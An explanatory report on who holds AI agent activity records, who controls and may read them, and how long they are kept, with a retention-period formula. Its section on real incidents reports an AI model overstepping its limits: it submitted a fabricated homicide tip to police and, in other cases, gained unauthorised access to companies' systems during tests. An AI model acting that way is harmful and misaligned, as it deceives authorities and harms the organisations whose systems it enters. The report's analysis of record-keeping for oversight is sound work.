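# Who Keeps AI Agent Activity Records, for How Long, and Who May Read Them

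## What agent activity records are and what holding them means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It may search the web, run commands, edit files, send messages or buy things. An agent activity record is any stored trace of that work, including the instructions that went in, the text that came out, the agent's calls to other software, screenshots, and details such as times and costs. Developers use these records to find faults, and AI companies use them to detect misuse. Employers, regulators and courts use them to learn what an agent did and on whose instructions. But several companies usually hold the records at once, and a company that holds a record may have no right to open or destroy it.

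The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used a working test rather than choosing among the existing definitions. A product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, accept a broad task without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things on a computer rather than only converse. The tool calls matter most for records because each can leave a trace in more than one place.

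### How the loop produces records

An agent runs in a loop. Software around the model, here called the orchestration platform, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or query a service. The orchestration platform carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns text with no tool call.

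Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then uses tools to read the code file and the test file, edit the code and rerun the tests, which now pass. Finally, it reports the fix in one sentence. The software emits messages throughout, starting with the session details, then the tool calls and their results, and ending with the final text, the cost and a session identifier. The user typed one line and got one sentence back, but anyone who saved the messages has the test failures, the text of both files, the edit and the cost.

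A language model on its own has no memory between calls, so the software has to supply the history each time. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a coding agent in which every pass is one model call containing the user's message and all earlier tool calls and results. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, acknowledges in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the data sent over a conversation with the company's coding agent grows quadratically. If each pass adds one portion of text, the *n*th request carries *n* portions, and a task of *n* passes sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions in total, which is 10 for four passes and 5,050 for a hundred.

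As a result, the model provider, the company that runs the model, receives far more than the user wrote. It also gets whatever the tools returned, and the last request alone contains nearly the whole history unless the software has compacted it. Compaction happens when the history nears the limit of what the model can take in. The software replaces older messages with a summary, and later requests no longer include the originals. Anthropic lets developers archive the full transcript just before this happens. If nobody does, and nobody kept the earlier requests, the summary may be the only remaining record of the first hours of a task.

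### Three stores for similar text

The same prompt can be stored in an abuse-monitoring log, in application state and in the deployer's own log. People often call all three "the logs", which causes much confusion about which copies a deletion promise covers.

An abuse-monitoring log belongs to the model provider. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it needs this log to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful uses. The log may contain prompts and responses, along with the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possibly dangerous". The provider decides what goes in the log, and customers can change that only through arrangements the provider offers. One such arrangement is zero data retention, under which the provider, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

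Application state is the data a service must store for a feature to work, such as a conversation the user can reopen, an uploaded file, or an agent session that continues after the user closes their laptop. The provider or the orchestration platform usually stores it on its servers, but the customer normally decides when to delete it. For instance, Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that transcripts from agents running on Anthropic's servers stay there until the customer deletes them. When a feature runs on the customer's machine, the state stays there too. Anthropic's tool for operating a computer leaves screenshots and files in the customer's environment, although the model must still receive a screenshot to act on it.

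The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for that use. It keeps its own log to trace faults, check costs and show afterwards what happened. Anthropic's agent software writes transcripts to the local disk and can copy them to a system the deployer runs. Anthropic can also export activity data to an outside monitoring service, so another vendor may hold the deployer's log, and that vendor's retention and access rules then apply. Some products give the deployer little to keep. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in 10 of their 30 agents and only summarised reasoning in 6. Twelve offered either no usage monitoring or just a notice when the user hit a usage limit.

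Deleting a saved conversation clears application state but does not necessarily delete the copy in the abuse-monitoring log, for which OpenAI lists a separate retention period. OpenAI also has a setting that keeps nearly all customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log but leaves application state in place.

AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, instead separates an agent's working memory, which the agent needs to do its job, from management logs, which record how each component ran. This distinction is useful, but it groups the provider's abuse log with the deployer's log, and the difference between those two is most of what matters for access. The guidance does explain why people disagree about management logs, which let an organisation audit every action but can also become what AEPD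 calls "hyper-surveillance" of the people using the agent.

Metadata is data about an exchange rather than its content, such as the time, the account, the session identifier and the amount of text processed. But OpenAI also counts classifier outputs as metadata, and a label reading "possible self-harm" would reveal a lot about a conversation even if nobody had kept the text. A promise about "content" may not cover any of this.

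### Four powers over one record

Having a record can mean having custody of it, holding the encryption key, having the right to read it, or having the right to delete it. Custody means holding the record physically or under a contract, whether or not the holder can read it. One party usually has all four for an ordinary paper file, but companies now deliberately divide them among different parties for agent records.

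Encryption shows the split most clearly. OpenAI lets business customers protect stored content with a customer-managed key, an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. OpenAI encrypts the content with a data key it generates, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key with a master key that never enters OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted content and can't read the content until the customer's service decrypts the data key. If the customer withdraws permission, the content stays on OpenAI's disks but nobody can read it. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* calls such data "shredded" and says this typically takes effect within an hour, with the delay caused by decrypted keys that OpenAI holds briefly in memory.

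So revoking the key effectively deletes the customer's records, but not selectively. At OpenAI, it permanently disables the customer's whole workspace. The key may also not cover every record. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a similar scheme in which the key protects only data written after it takes effect. The key is even less effective at stopping the provider from reading records, because the provider can unlock them for as long as it has permission to use the key. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the customer's cloud audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with the key, but this doesn't show each time a record is read. OpenAI warns its customers that there will be far fewer key requests than messages, since one unlocked data key serves many messages.

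A customer can also hold records it cannot read. When a zero-retention customer runs OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI sends the model's reasoning from earlier passes to the customer's machine in encrypted form, and the machine returns it with the next request. Bolin notes that OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data.

A company may hold data and be able to decrypt it but still not have the right to read it. For certain customers and models, for example, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires such review.

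A party can also have rights over a record it has never held. In US civil cases, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, reads this as covering any document the party has the legal right to obtain. Some federal circuits instead ask whether the party could get the document in practice (The Sedona Conference, 2024). Under the legal-right reading, a deployer with a contractual right to export transcripts from a provider's servers would seem to control them.

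The same phrase limits the legal hold, a duty to keep records past their normal deletion date because a court, an authority or an expected lawsuit requires it. A hold covers only records that a party has or controls. The law firm Morgan Lewis quotes a 2007 California case note on this point: "One cannot keep what one does not have."

European data protection law adds two roles. The controller decides why and how an organisation uses personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. AEPD illustrates them with an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks routes and weather, and buys the tickets. The employer is the controller, as it would be if an office assistant had done the booking. A company that supplies the agent as a service is a processor, as a hired travel agency would be. Real supply chains are more complicated,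 and the UK regulator, the ICO, lists working out who holds which role among the new risks that agents bring.

Suppose the employer in that example rents its agent from an orchestration platform, which stores the transcript of the booking and so has custody of it. A specialist security firm holds the master key for the employer. The employee has a legal right to a copy of the personal data about her, and so to read at least part of the transcript. The employer, as controller, has the right to order its deletion. If the employee asks for her copy, the employer must get the platform to fetch the transcript and the security firm's service to unlock it. If the security firm loses the key, the transcript becomes permanently unreadable, even though no contract gave that firm a right to delete it. If the trip ends in a lawsuit, a legal hold can stop the employer from ordering the transcript's deletion.

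### Why agents are harder than chatbots

In some respects, AI agents should make record-keeping easier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that, unlike human agents, they can be built to record their own activity automatically and in detail. An agent that books a trip, for example, can record every query it made and every price it compared, while a human assistant leaves some emails and a receipt. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already examined activity logs that would track an agent's use of outside tools and services.

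Long tasks are part of the problem. A chatbot record consists largely of what one person typed and the replies. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, Bolin writes, and most of the resulting text comes from files, inboxes and web pages. Users therefore cannot work out what is in the record by remembering what they asked. Much of it may concern people who never used the agent, such as those who wrote to an inbox it searched. AEPD adds that when one model serves several of an organisation's activities, personal data from all of them ends up in its logs, and the potential harm is greater when an outside company runs the model.

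Agents also act on other people's systems, whose owners keep their own records. Staufer and colleagues observe that browser agents work in environments run by third parties who may have no relationship with the agent's developer. Of the 30 agents they studied, six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one signed its requests so that a site could verify where they came from. A shop's log may therefore show what looks like a human visitor, with nothing to connect the visit to the agent's transcript, so that neither the shop nor the transcript's holder knows to ask the other for its record.

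A single agent task can also involve many companies. A chatbot user can question the one company that runs the chatbot, but an agent may pass data to any number of tool servers, the outside services it calls to search, send, buy or change something. OpenAI tells its customers that data sent to a tool server is subject to that server's own retention policy.

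## How one agent task leaves records with several companies

Suppose an employee at a small engineering firm asks an agent to read the workshop manager's email about drill bits, compare three suppliers and order from the cheapest one that can deliver by Friday. Her firm, the deployer, rents the agent from an orchestration platform. The platform buys model access from a cloud reseller, meaning a cloud company that sells another company's model as part of its own service. A tool server connects the agent to the firm's email, and the supplier that gets the order is the merchant.

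The platform sends her request to the model through the cloud company. The model issues a tool call to search the inbox, and the platform forwards it to the email tool server. The server returns two messages, which go into the next prompt. The model then issues calls to fetch pages from the three suppliers' websites, picks a supplier and issues a final call that places the order. The merchant replies with an order number, and the employee reads a one-line confirmation. By then at least six companies may have a record of the task.

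| Party | What it typically records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The employee's login and the purchase in its accounts | The steps inside the loop, unless the platform exports them |
| Orchestration platform | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and their results | What each outside company did with a request after receiving it |
| Cloud reseller | The account, time and size of each model request, and under some contracts the text | Which employee asked, unless the platform includes her name |
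| Model provider | Under some contracts, prompts, outputs and classifier results | The merchant's handling of the order |
| Email tool server | The search, the credential used and the messages returned | Why the agent wanted them and what it did next |
| Merchant | The order, payment and delivery address | The email, the rival prices and often the fact that an agent was buying |

The platform's record is the most complete. But if 500 drill bits arrive instead of 50, the platform's transcript shows only what the agent sent, and the merchant's record shows what the merchant received, so someone has to compare the two to find the mistake. The two suppliers that didn't get the order also have a record of the visit in their web logs, but they probably don't know what it was for.

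### Custody under cloud resale

The table's entries for the cloud reseller and the model provider are vague because which of them holds the text depends on the contract. Customers can buy Claude in at least six ways. Anthropic lists itself as the data processor when they buy from it directly, through Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud), through Microsoft Foundry, or through the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google Cloud version that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor, and Anthropic refers customers to that company's retention rules.

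Amazon and Google each offer two Claude services with different processors, so knowing that a company runs Claude on Amazon isn't enough to tell who has its prompts. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for the newest Claude models wherever customers buy them, but who handles the retained data still depends on the service. Anthropic handles it on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, while on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform it stays in the cloud company's environment. Anthropic also lists itself as the processor for Foundry, even though Foundry includes a version of Claude hosted on Microsoft's own cloud, so the location of the servers isn't a reliable guide either.

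If the platform in the example uses Bedrock, Amazon holds any copy of the prompts retained under that service. The engineering firm has no contract with Amazon for the model, so it would have to ask the platform to obtain that copy.

These arrangements don't cover the tools. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside services. OpenAI leaves retention to the recipient's own policies, both for MCP servers and for anything its tools send to third parties over a network connection. Anthropic excludes third-party tools and websites from its zero-retention arrangement. It also warns that when its web tool fetches a page, the publisher may keep the address and other details of the request. On a supplier's search page, the address often includes the search terms.

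A firm could therefore negotiate zero data retention with the model provider and still leave the workshop manager's message, word for word, in the log of a quickly installed email connector. The firm usually can't negotiate retention with the merchant, because it is an ordinary customer and the merchant keeps records of the firm's orders for its own purposes.

### Controllers and processors

In the UK, a contract that settles who stores the prompts doesn't necessarily settle who is legally responsible for the personal data in them. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* (August 2024) bases that responsibility on who has real influence over why and how the data is processed. A processor can choose the hardware or the security measures, but a controller decides which types of data to use and from what sources. A company can be a controller for one activity and a processor for another,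 so the regulator assesses each activity separately.

When a business deploys someone else's model, the ICO thinks the developer may be a joint controller with the business, a processor following the business's instructions, or not involved in the processing at all. For "closed-access" models, where the customer has little access to a model's inner workings, the ICO thinks the developer is unlikely to be only a processor. The developer's earlier choices of training data, design and safety measures partly determine how the model will handle the customer's data.

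Developers objected that they should be responsible as controllers for building models but not for customers' use of them, according to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, which responds to 16 submissions. A trade body added that under joint control the stronger company could push its obligations onto the weaker one, and that people asking for their data might wait longer. The ICO kept its position, though it stressed that joint controllers need not share responsibility equally. It also rejected the idea that a developer can remain a processor while using customers' data to improve its own models, because the developer is then acting for its own purposes. The same reasoning seems to apply to a provider that keeps an abuse-monitoring log to enforce its own policies, although the ICO was discussing model improvement rather than logs.

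It's much less clear how this applies to agents. The 2024 analysis mentions third-party agents and plug-ins (its example is a travel-booking site), but its worked scenarios cover training, fine-tuning and applications built on a model. The scenario closest to the drill-bit order involves a consultancy that analyses a company's query data. The consultancy is a processor if it follows the company's instructions, but could be a joint controller if those instructions are high-level and it relies heavily on its own judgement.

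Agents run on high-level instructions. The employee said "compare suppliers", and the software picked which messages to open and whose personal data went into the prompt. The platform arguably has some of a controller's influence, because it built the software that makes those choices. Another view is that the employer keeps all of that influence, because it decided to use the agent and gave it access to the inbox.

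In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO leans towards holding organisations responsible but doesn't say which one. Developers and deployers may lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The ICO says it will be essential to identify "one or more" controllers. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* that the report isn't formal guidance and that its accountability section is half a page long.

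In May 2026 the ICO promised dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27 (ICO, 2026). Its call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, covered logging and who counts as a controller (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). For now, the engineering firm and its platform have to work out their roles from a scenario about a consultancy.

### Joining the records

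An investigator has to match the records from different companies. Timestamps alone are unreliable for this when a merchant takes many orders a minute. The usual solution is a shared trace identifier, a string that one system creates at the start of a task and passes on so that every later system can record it in its own log. Each log entry also includes a reference to the entry that caused it, so the investigator can reconstruct the order of events.

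Anthropic's agent software does this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording and exporting such traces. Anthropic says each model request and tool call becomes an entry in the trace. If the agent hands work to a second agent, that agent's entries appear under the call that started it. The software can also pass the identifier to the commands it runs. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar link in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, where one prompt identifier connects everything that followed from a single request.

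The deployer chooses where the export goes. Anthropic's add-in for Microsoft Office, for example, sends its trace data directly from each user's browser to a collector that the customer runs.

The agent software's default settings, however, would cause trouble in a dispute. Export is off until a developer enables it. Even then, the trace records which tools ran and for how long, but not the text the agent read or wrote, so it would show that the agent searched the inbox but not what it found. The trace also identifies the credential that the application used to call Anthropic. On a platform with many customers, that credential belongs to the platform, and the employee's name appears only if the developer adds it. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the software drops the data without reporting an error. A developer can change most of these settings, but has to do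 so before a problem occurs.

Linking records between companies is harder. A trace identifier helps only if the next company records it, and a merchant's website may ignore it. In the example, the best link is probably the order number, which appears in both the merchant's system and the platform's transcript.

A delegation token could be a better way to link the companies' records. Like any access token, it is a credential that a program shows to a service to prove what it may do, but it also states on whose behalf the program is acting. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a calendar service token that names the agent and the user, permits the agent to write to the calendar until a stated time, and carries the trace identifier. A merchant that accepted such tokens would have to check them before taking an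 order, so it would be more likely to record them than an identifier it could ignore.

Their paper is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops the internet's technical standards. It is a first version from May 2026 that expires on 19 November, so it is still far from being a standard. It proposes that each party record its own part of the task. The user's system records instructions and approvals, the agent's side records actions and handovers, and each service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. Further records track changes in permission, because a purchasing agent that runs for weeks may have authority to spend on Monday and lose it by Thursday. An auditor then follows the shared identifiers from one company's records to the next, without needing a central system to match them.

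Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a hostile service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. The design also creates privacy risks. If the agent gave all three suppliers the same identifier, they could compare records and discover that one buyer had approached them all. The information passed along can also reveal who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was.

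One remedy in the draft is to replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque code whenever a request leaves the company, and to keep the key to the code only in the company's own audit store. This protects the employee, but if the store loses the key, the merchant's record can no longer be traced to her. The ICO's questions to the industry also cover six-part IDs for agents, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026).

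### How long a complete trace survives

Even with good identifiers, a task can't be fully traced once one of the companies has deleted its records. If all the records start on the same day, a complete trace lasts only as long as the shortest retention period. For example, if the platform keeps its transcript until the firm deletes it, the prompts stay in a log for 30 days, the merchant keeps orders for six years, and the email tool server clears its log after 14 days, the complete trace lasts 14 days.

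Long tasks shorten this further, because the first records start to age before the last ones are created. If a task takes *D* days and the holder with the shortest retention period, *R* days, takes part from the start, the complete trace exists for *R* − *D* days after the task ends. For example, if a purchase takes ten days and the tool server keeps its records for 14, that leaves four days to investigate. If the purchase takes three weeks, the complete trace never exists.

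Records also disappear by accident, through failed exports or careless deletion. If the model provider keeps nothing because a cloud company handles the prompts, the example has five holders. If each holder independently has a 95% chance of keeping its part, the chance of a complete trace is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten holders, it would be about 60%. To raise the chance to 95% with five holders, each would need to be about 99% reliable.

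The 0.95 is only an illustration, and real failures may not be independent. Even if they aren't, the chance of a complete trace from five holders at 0.95 each is still between 75%, if no two ever fail together, and 95%, if they always fail together.

If each of the five parts had a second, independent copy that was just as reliable, the chance that at least one copy of every part survived would rise to nearly 99%. Agent records already contain a lot of duplication, since the last model request repeats most of the earlier tool results. But the platform's copy of the merchant's reply can't show what the merchant's own system recorded.

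### Who should keep the records

How to divide custody and access among these companies is still an open research problem. One option is to make the deployer the main custodian. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects US courts and regulators to generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible. It cites a California law that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The firm advises companies to keep logs and document which vendor is responsible for what. A deployer that will have to explain the agent's actions has a strong reason to keep the evidence, and it can set its own retention period instead of depending on the shortest period set by any company involved.

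On the other hand, the deployer may also be the defendant, in which case the party with the most to lose from the evidence would hold the main copy. The deployer would also have a detailed record of its employees' work. A small firm may have nobody to run a collector, and the deployer of a consumer agent may be a private individual. The ICO doubts that members of the public could maintain governance of an agent without help. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep only the logs "under their control", which may leave out much of what the other companies hold.

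Making the orchestration platform the hub for these records would be simpler, because it already handles nearly every step and an investigator could start with one request instead of six. Anthropic's hosted agent service comes close, since it runs both the agent and the model and stores the transcripts. But a hub would collect many firms' correspondence in one place, where a single breach could expose all of it. The platform's operator would also be giving evidence about its own software. For this reason, Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the audit store to be separate from the agent, whose record of itself can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

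They would have each party record its own part. Contracts or legislation would have to require the parties to produce those records on request. Companies with opposing interests would hold separate accounts of the same order, so a false entry by one would conflict with the other's. No company would need to send its whole log to another. But the shortest retention period and the 77% figure weaken this arrangement most. The firm would have to pursue several companies, including some it has no contract with, and the trade body's worry about slow answers under joint control would also apply.

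The numbers support keeping both a full copy at the deployer and separate records at the companies it dealt with. The engineering firm could have the platform export every trace with the text included and the employee's name attached, though this would make the firm's own store more sensitive. It could also write a minimum retention period into its contracts with the platform and the operator of the email tool server. The firm probably can't get the merchant to agree to one, but the merchant needs to keep sales records anyway, and the firm can identify the sale by its order number.

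## How long records are kept and how to choose a period

Retention periods in use at the end of 2026 range from about ten minutes to six years, and some records have no end date. The table lists the main periods that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their business customers. Where a company gives a period but doesn't say when it starts, it is assumed to start when the company creates the record.

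| Company | Record | Period | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days | The request |
| OpenAI | Stored model response | At least 30 days by default | The response |
| OpenAI | Saved conversation or hosted agent | Until the customer deletes it | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Data from its Assistants service | 30 days | Deletion by the customer |
| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs of its strongest models | 30 days | The request |
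| Anthropic | Hosted agent session | Until the customer deletes it | Nothing |
| Anthropic | Content flagged by its safety systems | Up to 2 years | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Transcript from an agent on a user's computer | 6 years by default | The session |
| Anthropic | Activity feed for administrators | 6 years | The logged event |

When a retention period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days in total. For its Assistants service, it removes data from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it, and keeps data that nobody deletes indefinitely. Anthropic's two-year period for flagged content could run from the conversation or from the flag. An organisation writing its own policy for agents should probably count from the end of the task, because otherwise the first entries of a long task will expire before the last ones.

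OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for more than 30 days if the law requires it, including under a court preservation order, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Anthropic's office and coding agents can run on an employee's own computer. Administrators can retrieve transcripts of those sessions, which Anthropic stores for six years unless the customer has set a different finite period for conversations. This is the longest retention period, though many users would expect such records to be short-lived. Transcripts from the cloud version of the office agent have no default retention period.

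### The legal minimum and maximum

The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the provider, here the company that supplies the finished AI system, which may not be the company that runs the model. Article 26(6) covers deployers. The duty applies only to logs that the system generates automatically and that the provider or deployer controls. The law firm Cooley lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The rule would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that orders drill bits.

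Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to comply, because the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If rejected applicants usually complain after eight months, a hiring firm that deletes its logs after six would have trouble defending that choice. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

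These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 19 and 26. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless they are substantially modified afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

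Once the duties apply, a firm that uses an AI agent for hiring won't be able to rely on a model provider's 30-day log and will need to arrange to keep a copy of the records it controls for longer. A written retention policy may not be enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have one but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

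The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form for no longer than its purposes require. The principle sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to name a purpose and justify a period for it. The possibility that the data might be needed one day is unlikely to be enough.

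Data protection law prevails over the AI Act if the two conflict, because both articles apply "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. A direct conflict seems unlikely during the first six months, since complying with a legal duty is itself a purpose for keeping records. Storage limitation matters more after that, and for material the logging duty never covered, such as the full text of every email an agent opened.

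### A rule for choosing

Between the minimum and the maximum, an organisation can choose a period by considering the effect of keeping a record for one more day. The extra day adds to the storage bill and carries some risk that the record will leak or that someone will misuse it, but the record will still be available if somebody needs it that day. The organisation should keep the record until the expected benefit of another day falls to the storage cost plus the expected harm from leaks and misuse.

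Let *p* be the probability that anyone ever needs the record and *V* its value to the organisation if they do. Storage costs *c* per day, and *h* is the expected harm from one day's exposure. Suppose that the delay before the need arises follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days. This means that a need that hasn't arisen yet is no more or less likely to arise tomorrow because the record is old. The expected value of still having the record on day *t* is then

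(*pV* / *m*) × exp(−*t* / *m*)

where exp(*x*) is the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The value is highest at the start and shrinks steadily, while the cost stays at *c* + *h* per day. Setting them equal on day *T* and solving for *T* gives

*T* = *m* ln( *pV* / (*m*(*c* + *h*)) )

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the average delay is 60 days, *pV* is $0.50 and the total daily cost is $0.001, the formula gives a period of 127 days. A *pV* of $0.50 could represent a 1-in-1,000 chance of needing a record worth $500. On the first day, keeping the record is worth $0.50/60, or about 0.83 cents, which is about eight times the daily cost. That value halves every 42 days, so it falls to roughly the daily cost after three halvings.

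The share of needs that arise within *T* days is 1 − exp(−*T*/*m*). A 30-day period would cover 39% of them, 127 days would cover 88%, and 180 days would cover 95%. Extending the period from 30 to 127 days costs about 10 cents per record and returns about 24 cents. Extending it further to 180 days costs another 5 cents but returns only 3.5, so the second extension isn't worthwhile in this example.

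These numbers are illustrative, and *h* in particular is hard to estimate. The formula can also be run backwards to find the *pV* that would justify a given period. With the same delay and daily cost, 30 days is right for a record with a *pV* of about 10 cents, and 180 days for one with about $1.20. If *pV* is below 6 cents, the organisation should delete the record at once. A six-year period would need a *pV* of more than $400 trillion, so companies that keep records that long must be preparing for needs that arise much later, such as audits and lawsuits.

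A wrong guess about the average delay, *m*, has a limited effect on the retention period. A longer delay is a reason to keep records longer, but it also spreads the same chance of needing them over more days, so each extra day of storage is worth less. With *pV* and the daily cost as above, the formula gives at most 184 days for any value of *m*.

The formula also depends on whose costs and benefits it counts. A company choosing its own period will use the record's value to itself, which could be negative if the record would help someone sue the company. People the agent has harmed would value the same record much more. This is a good reason for a legal minimum, since a company acting only in its own interest may delete the record too early.

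### Long tails and lawsuits

Real delays may not be exponential. Many waiting times have a long tail, with most cases arriving early and a few very late. A Pareto distribution, a standard long-tailed curve, can have the same 60-day average but leave a chance of (1 + *t*/60)⁻² that the need arises after day *t*. Under this curve, 2% of needs arise after a year, compared with about 0.2% under the exponential curve.

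A long tail is a reason to keep the most valuable records much longer, but a weak reason to keep everything. With the long tail, the best period for the 50-cent record falls from 127 days to 93, because more of the needs arise in the first few weeks. For a record worth 100 times as much, it rises from 404 days to 651.

Lawsuits and fines are different because the law sets a deadline for them. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office has five years to fine the companies it supervises, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continues, the day it stops. These companies include those that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents would seem to be covered. If a case is equally likely to start at any time in those five years, one more day of storage is worth as much in the fourth year as in the first, so the company should keep the record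 for the full five years or not keep it for this purpose at all. At $0.001 a day, five years of storage costs $1.83, which a 1-in-100,000 chance of needing a record worth $200,000 would just justify.

If claimants tend to file just before the deadline, a record may be worth little on most days and a lot in the final month. Checking only the value of keeping it one more day then gives the wrong answer, so the organisation has to compare the total value of all the remaining days with their total cost.

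### Delays in real incidents

A false police tip shows how long it can take before someone needs a record. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms.

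Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that it and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

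A 30-day log would have expired on 17 August, six weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed, while a 127-day log would have lasted until late November. The police also needed to have kept their copy, even though it was spam, to confirm what Anthropic told them.

A break-in from January 2026 took longer to find. It was one of four times that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests because of a configuration mistake. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic disclosed the other three incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the January one only in August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search had missed a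 set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The delay was between 182 and 242 days, depending on the exact dates, so a log kept for exactly six months would already have been deleted.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations broken into in the three incidents known by then had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them. When victims' own records don't reveal a break-in, the transcript held by the company running the agent may be the only way to discover it.

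Two cases can't establish an average delay. If the average were about 142 days, the midpoint between these two, and the other values stayed the same, the formula would give 179 days, which would still have been too short to cover the January break-in. The true average could also be longer than the known cases suggest, because people find incidents like these in stored records and may never discover one whose record has already expired.

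Both delays also depended on when someone decided to look. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Old records can therefore become more useful when search tools improve. The formula leaves this out because it treats *p* as fixed.

The same search found only four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million, so any single transcript rarely matters. At that rate, a *pV* of 50 cents would value finding one incident at $60 million, ignoring every other use of the transcripts. A *pV* of 50 cents therefore seems far too high for a typical test transcript. However, a test transcript may also cost much less than $0.001 a day to keep if it contains few people's personal data, and the retention period depends on the ratio of *pV* to the daily cost. A customer's inbox would have a very different ratio from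 a test run, so it makes little sense to give both the same period.

### Alternatives to one fixed period

One alternative is to keep records of riskier actions longer. Reading a public web page might justify 30 days, changing an internal file six months, and sending money or changing someone's access rights several years. In the formula, multiplying *pV* by ten adds 138 days if the average delay stays at 60 days.

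The main difficulty is deciding in advance which actions are risky. In the Philadelphia test, Anthropic's instructions listed the actions it was worried about, and submitting a form wasn't among them. A retention policy based on the same list would have put the record of the false tip in the lowest tier and deleted it after 30 days. A safer test is whether the action changed anything outside the organisation's own systems, which would have covered the form. The riskiest action should also set the period for the whole task, because a mistake may start in a harmless step. For example, an agent that orders 500 drill bits instead of 50 may have misread an email earlier in the task.

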